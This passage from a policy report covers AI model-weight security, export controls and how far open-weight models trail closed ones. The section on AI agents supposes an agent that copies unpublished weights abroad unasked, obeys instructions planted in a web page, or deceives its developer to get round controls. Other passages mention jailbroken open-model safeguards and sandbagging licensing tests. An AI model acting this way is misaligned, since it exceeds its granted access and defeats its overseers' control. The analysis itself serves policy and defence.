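|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary, widely available security tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Few, monitored copies of the weights; external security reviews |
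| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage network; eight independent layers |

The experts agreed closely on the measures for the lowest two levels and much less on those for the highest two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. They also disagreed about whether a developer has to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The levels are therefore more useful as shared terms for discussing security than as a guarantee that the weights are secure.

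In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is the first revision of a detailed standard for data centres at that level, but developers have yet to build data centres that meet it.

Leading developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates from the outside that they are at roughly SL3, which would mean they are not ready for a serious attempt by a state to steal their weights.

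Their plans are somewhat easier to compare. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an older forum post, quotes an Anthropic policy that promised protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" once its models could greatly accelerate AI progress. The post compares that standard to SL5 but says Anthropic probably would not meet it in time. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Google DeepMind's plans went only as far as SL4, for AI that could fully automate AI research.

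METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to secure weights in 11 developers' published policies, so written commitments are now normal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that even the fuller frameworks, published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Without these, outsiders have little basis for checking a claimed security level.

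### The security conditions of the 2025 rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was much more specific than these policies. A company that used its licence exception to store controlled weights outside the 19 favoured places needed a site that met three sets of conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security copied some of these from the standards for sensitive government data:

- **Facilities.** The data centre had to meet the federal government's FedRAMP High standard and pass a yearly outside assessment. It could have no windows in its server areas. It needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
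- **Computers and networks.** The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to work out how much data each interface to the weights legitimately needed to send, and cap its output accordingly.
- **Staff.** The operator had to vet people with unescorted access. It was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and to run a programme against insider threats.

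There was an extra condition for any interface fast enough to let the weights out in six months or less. It had to be a narrow, well-defined API that the operator had secured against attempts to extract the model. For a 2-terabyte file, six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the condition would apply at a rate of:

- 2 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127 kilobytes a second

At four bytes per token, that is about 32,000 tokens a second, or some 630 simultaneous conversations, which any popular chatbot would exceed. The condition still allowed such a service, but it prevented the operator from giving outside users broader access to the machines holding the weights.

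The conditions fall between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. RAND lists dedicated devices at SL3 and compliance with FedRAMP High at SL4. The rule did not require SL4's hardware-enforced output limits or SL5's isolated network.

The conditions applied only to weights stored abroad, which left a serious gap. A laboratory that kept its only copy in California did not have to meet them, although a foreign intelligence service would be just as interested in that copy. BIS was mainly concerned that each export, even to a trusted company in an allied country, increases the risk of theft or diversion.

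Operators had until 15 January 2026 to comply with these conditions, but by then the government had promised not to enforce the rule, so its repeal changed little in practice. The repeal did remove the only federal export rule that set out how to guard weights, along with the yearly assessments that BIS could have inspected. It also ended the licence requirement that would have made stealing the largest closed models an export offence as well as theft.

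The rule that BIS published in its place requires data centres to check who is renting their chips, including whether those customers have owners from China or other arms-embargoed countries. It is aimed at controlling access to computing power, not at preventing the theft of model weights.

### Duties under other laws

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest general duty. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in 4E091. The duty applies to American and Chinese companies that sell their models in the EU, wherever they keep the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

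A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains what "adequate" can mean. Signatories set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to SL3. The code's measures include registering every device that holds unreleased weights and encrypting the weights in storage and in transit. The code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download, for the same reason that BIS excluded such models from 4E091. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, still have to satisfy the Act in some other way.

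California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with modest measures if it describes them accurately and follows them.

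The reporting duties differ even more. Signatories to the EU code must send an initial report within five days of learning that their weights have leaked in a serious breach. Under SB 53, theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a Californian model and use it secretly for a year without triggering that part of the law. This definition is poor because a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

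Britain relies mainly on guidance. In 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre and foreign partners published guidelines for secure AI development, and in January 2025 the government added a voluntary code of practice. The law is firmer on theft, and stealing a trade secret for a foreign power can bring up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023.

In both the UK and the EU, if the weights count as personal data, the developer must also secure them appropriately and normally report a breach to the privacy regulator within 72 hours. A hospital's small fine-tuned model could therefore be subject to stricter reporting rules than a much more powerful model that reveals no personal information.

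China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their systems under a five-grade scheme and to prevent data leaks and theft. The grades are based on how much harm a failure would cause, while RAND's levels are based on the attacker's strength. Treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence, an idea reported in July 2026, could deter insiders, but it might also make engineers afraid to report their own mistakes.

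| Jurisdiction | Main duty to guard weights | Duty to report theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal duty; large developers under SB 53 must publish and follow their own plans | Under SB 53, if it results in death or injury |
| European Union | Adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; within five days for signatories of the code |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, unless the weights are personal data | Normally within 72 hours if the weights are personal data |
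| China | Graded protection of networks | General duty to report network security incidents |

### When an AI agent copies the weights

Suppose a company in California tells an AI agent to keep a model running reliably. When a storage system starts to fail, the agent uses the company's account to rent a server in Brazil and copies the unpublished weights there. Nobody asked it to use a foreign server. The case is plausible, given that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

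If the model is an ordinary chatbot, export law hardly restricts the transfer. The file has left the United States, but it is probably EAR99 and needs no licence for Brazil.

If the model is the radar network, the company needed a licence that it didn't have. The American definition of an export does not require a human to carry it out. An AI system is not a legal person, so the exporter is probably the company, which gave the agent the account and access to the file. A criminal conviction, unlike a civil penalty, would require proof that the company acted wilfully, which would be hard to show unless managers knew the agent did such things and let it continue.

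Under the encryption rule, the copy in Brazil might not be an export at all if the agent encrypted the file properly before sending it and left the only key in California. If the agent chose a server in China, the exemption would depend on whether anyone had "intentionally" stored the file there. The regulations do not specify whose intention counts when a program makes the choice. BIS could reasonably attribute the agent's choice to the company, since otherwise companies could avoid responsibility by giving agents more freedom.

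The EU and British rules are harder to apply here, because they depend on who decided to transmit the file, and the company could argue that nobody did. A court might answer that the company decided when it let the agent move files without approval, but that stretches the meaning of "decided". China's current registration duty would probably not apply, because the company has not sold or licensed the technology or come under foreign control. Only a specific instruction from the commerce ministry would clearly require it to register.

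If an outsider plants instructions in a web page, and an AI agent reads them and sends the weights to the outsider's server, American law can treat the outsider as having caused the release, just as if he had used a stolen password. If an employee told the agent to send the weights, the employee is responsible in the same way, and the company may be liable too.

Security rules apply to the agent more easily because they do not depend on finding an exporter. The EU code expressly counts a model copying out its own weights as a serious incident. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but an agent that openly made a backup would not meet that test. The most useful precautions are technical. A company can deny the agent permission to read the weight file, require two people to approve any large transfer,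 and cap outgoing traffic, which slows an agent as much as a human thief.

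## Limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities between states

A hostile government or a criminal group may be able to buy, license or download a model instead of stealing it. Export controls on missiles and nerve agents aim to prevent such lawful acquisition, a policy called non-proliferation. The AI abilities that worry governments most are hacking and helping to make biological weapons.

### The case for controlling weights

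Supporters of controls on weights make three claims. Few companies can train a leading model, so a government has few to supervise. Each company's work ends up in a single file, so officials know what to control. At first the developer has the only copy, so officials can act before anyone else gets one. BIS used much the same reasoning when it wrote 4E091.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, reject the comparison some people make between model weights and enriched uranium, which is hard to make and essential for a bomb. They argue that a commercial model is different because hundreds of millions of people depend on it as a service. For the weight file itself, the bigger difference is that a single leak may be permanent. Other developers can also train models with the same abilities, and if they publish the weights, controlling the original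 file achieves nothing more. The control's usefulness therefore depends on how long those developers take.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had at least the same score as an open model on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026. These figures leave out models that companies had trained but not released.

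Other general measures give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives about three months for October 2025, so the gap did not shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch AI's figures give little reason to expect that.

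*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to a model's real abilities, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

The most useful evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns hacking, and much of it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports mid-2026 tests on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed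 model released nearly seven months before it. Overall, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months in most of 2025.

Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 looked stronger on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot, its developer, chose to publish. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and Opus 4.8 on 30, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

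Two later results are consistent with AISI's estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
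|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

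### Testing the three claims

The first claim is true only for a few months at a time. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. If the department had kept its restrictions, they would have denied foreigners that level of hacking ability for at most 145 days. On 1 December Amazon, an American company, published the weights of Ergo, a model whose general score equals Fable 5's.

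A single file contains a model's learned abilities, but an attacker also needs computing power and a program that lets the model act, both of which are becoming cheap. A full run on AISI's 32-step network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that anyone can download is also more dangerous than the same model behind an API, because the developer cannot watch for misuse or ban users. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

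The third claim is correct, since governments always have a chance to act before a model is released, but they use it unevenly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models and, so far, apparently no open ones, even though the period before release is the last chance to act on an open model. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 registered models by the end of 2025. The requirement gives Chinese officials a control that American officials lack, although it evidently did not stop Z.ai from publishing a model that can write working exploits.

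### Compute, size or tested ability

The American rule of January 2025 and the Chinese draft of October 2026 both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The agreement is less useful than it looks, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, which is a common rough estimate. Over the 21 months between the two documents, the need would fall by a factor of:

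- 2^(21 ÷ 8) ≈ 6.2

In October 2026, a developer could then use about 1.6 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that took 10^26 in January 2025. Distillation can further reduce the number of operations needed.

Size is no better as a guide. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the Chinese threshold of 2 trillion. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes GLM-5.3 as a small model that somehow matches leading American ones. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A rule based on size would therefore have singled out the weaker hacker of the two. (In practice the draft leaves out both, because their weights are already public.)

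Testing comes closest to measuring what governments care about, but it also has problems. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its set-up to get their best performance, and it warns that its results don't apply to abilities other than hacking. Developers can't plan around a test result because they can't know it before training. Companies advertise high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they would have a reason to make their models do badly on a licensing test, since a low score would spare them the licensing paperwork.

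| Threshold | When the developer knows | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Before training | Officials with access to the developer's records | Better methods make it too lenient over time |
| 2 trillion parameters | Before training | Anyone with the file | Misses small, capable models |
| Global top ten | After rivals' releases | Anyone, once there is an agreed ranking | Changes when other companies release models |
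| Tested ability | After training | A skilled tester with access to the model | Costly, and depends on the tester's effort |

A government could use compute or size to decide which developers must submit a model for testing, and use the test result to decide whether the model needs a licence. The compute or size threshold would have to be low enough to include models like GLM-5.3, so more developers would have to submit models. Most of those models would pass easily, so a quick first round of tests might be enough for them.

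### Whether controls push users to foreign models

The critics' main argument is that when one country restricts its models, users turn to another country's. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the events after the June letter as support. By their account, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the next day, and the day after that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

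They call all three announcements responses to the letter. That can only be partly true, because training a model takes time and Interconnects dates the release of GLM-5.2 to 22 June. The companies could have changed their advertising in time to respond to the letter, and Sakana clearly did.

Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* adds that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It notes that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue. Much of this growth came before June 2026, and low prices explain it at least as well as fear of American export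 controls.

The June letter is also a poor test of controls on weights, because it cut off a service that people were using, and 4E091 did not restrict that kind of service. The critics' argument applies better to customers who need a copy of the weights on their own machines, such as a bank that can't let its data leave the country. If an American company needs a licence to supply that copy and is likely to be refused, the bank will probably download a Chinese model.

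Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. This is good evidence that controls do not preserve a lead indefinitely, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Just Security's article, otherwise critical of the American strategy, accepts that export controls "may buy time".

### What a few months are worth

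Delays in the spread of AI capabilities have given cybersecurity defenders valuable time. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had similarly strong abilities. AISI also describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

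Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 some Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In such cases, publishing the fix helps attackers, and extra months help defenders only if they also deliver updates faster.

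October 2026 brought so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also notes that much repair work is happening out of public view, and that strained emergency teams may be a sign that the system is working. Disclosures can rise because defenders are finding more flaws, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks succeed.

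Supporters of open release argue that it also helps defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His point is more persuasive for hospitals than for large software companies, which can use the same models to check their own code before release.

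This delay arose because Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos Preview and developers of open models needed time to catch up, not because weights required a licence. A control on closed weights would lengthen the delay only if a developer wanted to sell its best model to a dangerous buyer, or if a legal duty to guard the weights prevented a theft. Preventing a theft is the more likely case, because developers of leading closed models rarely sell the weights.

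### Why Wassenaar is slow

Many of these weaknesses come from countries acting alone, and the natural place to agree on a common control-list entry would be the Wassenaar Arrangement. Technical experts from member governments work on proposals during the year, and at a yearly meeting in Vienna, usually in December, the members adopt those that nobody opposes. Each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members can't veto each other's sales, unlike members of CoCom, the Western group that Wassenaar replaced in 1996, who could veto sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members report some refusals to each other, but one member can still approve a sale that another has refused.

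Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and many other members have restricted technology exports to it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has little reason to approve new entries that those countries would use against it. The group still updates its control lists, but proposed entries for the most advanced chips and quantum computers failed. An entry for model weights would face the same obstacle, and it would not bind China, where most of the leading open models come from.

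Even without a hostile member, agreement can take years to have an effect. In December 2013 the group added entries for tools that generate or deliver intrusion software. When BIS proposed to put them into American law in 2015, security companies objected that the wording would cover ordinary research on vulnerabilities. The members revised the text, and BIS published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the agreement. By comparison, open models currently take four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones.

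Allies have moved faster by agreeing on the wording of controls outside Wassenaar and adopting it nationally, as Britain did with its 2024 entries for quantum computers and advanced chips. The United States followed that September and, as an incentive, created a licence exception for exports of the new items to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The same approach could work for weights, but it depends on a description that everyone can apply. The quantum entries use the number of working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and their error rate, which engineers can measure, but there is no equally simple measurement for a model's ability to hack.

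### Biological design tools and Resolution 1540

For biological weapons, the equivalent body is the Australia Group, which has coordinated controls on chemical and biological items since 1985. It also decides by consensus, but neither Russia nor China is a member, so a new entry has a better chance of being adopted. Its lists cover dangerous pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. They also cover software for certain machines that make DNA, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data.

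That entry comes closest to controlling AI for biology, but it covers software for a listed machine. A biological design tool is a model trained on proteins or DNA that proposes new sequences. It would usually fall outside the entry, because its user can order the result from any laboratory supplier.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would also miss such tools. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. With the BIS formula of six operations per weight for each piece of data, training took roughly:

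- 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

This is about one forty-fifth of the threshold. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Training data is probably a better indicator of such a model's danger than compute, so the Australia Group could write an entry covering models trained on data from listed pathogens. Like the other controls, the entry would not apply to weights that are already public.

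General chatbots raise the same concern. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that four leading American developers disclosed in mid-2025 that their models' biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts. The article warns that rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be increasing the risk. They could do so by impeding safety testing. To check whether a model gives dangerous answers about a listed virus, a tester has to ask for them, and showing the answers to a foreign colleague may be an export of controlled technology.

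UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state, including Russia and China, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups and to control the export of related materials. These include technology that could be used to design or produce such weapons, if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. If the Australia Group listed biological design tools, that would therefore strengthen the case that all states have to control them. The resolution does not cover hacking tools, and because it is aimed at non-state groups, it would not settle whether one government may sell a model to another.

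### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers the use of AI and doesn't restrict exports. In September 2026 the two governments were arguing over distillation.

The United States and China nevertheless state similar fears. BIS cited the danger of terrorists or other non-state groups obtaining powerful AI when it justified 4E091, and China's commerce ministry did the same when it explained its October draft. Neither government gains if a criminal group can attack power grids, so keeping such capabilities from these groups is a more promising subject for talks than the race for the best model. Xi's call in July for AI that stays secure and controllable also leaves some room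 for limits on open release.

Talks could start with testing. American and British institutes have tested Chinese open models without permission because the weights are public. If Chinese institutes ran the same tests and published the results, the two sides could at least compare findings before discussing a rule. Closed models would be harder to test because a company or its government would have to give foreign testers access. An agreement limited to malicious-code tools would also be easier for both sides than one on large models, because neither country has a large legitimate export trade in such tools.

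### What a common entry would have to define

SIPRI would base controls first on how AI is used, rather than on model files. Existing treaties set out when states should refuse a licence for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets criteria for conventional arms. States have no comparable agreement on which military or security uses of AI are too dangerous to supply. SIPRI suggests that they first publish their positions on this, and that fully autonomous weapons might be one use that should face especially strict control. The Arms Trade Treaty itself has gaps in its membership, since China has joined but the United States has signed without ratifying and Russia has done neither.

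A position on uses would help officials judge a licence application, but it would not tell a developer whether to apply. For that, a common list entry for weights would have to define at least the following:

- **The file.** Governments would have to choose between listing only the weights and adding the related files, as the Chinese draft does. A common entry would also need a rule for rounded, fine-tuned and merged copies.
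- **The threshold and the tester.** If the entry depends on ability, governments have to agree on the tests, on who runs them, and on whether one country accepts another's result. Otherwise the same model could need a licence in London and not in Tokyo.
- **Published weights.** Governments would have to decide whether publication lifts the control and, if so, whether closed models weaker than the best open one also escape it, as they did under 4E091.
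- **The transfer.** States would have to agree whether copying weights to the developer's own servers abroad needs a licence, and whether giving a foreign employee access counts as an export.
- **Updates.** Wassenaar normally revises its lists once a year, and a model can go from the frontier to a free download in less time than that. Governments could write the tests into the entry and let a technical body change the passing score, but some would be reluctant to give up control over what their own companies may sell.
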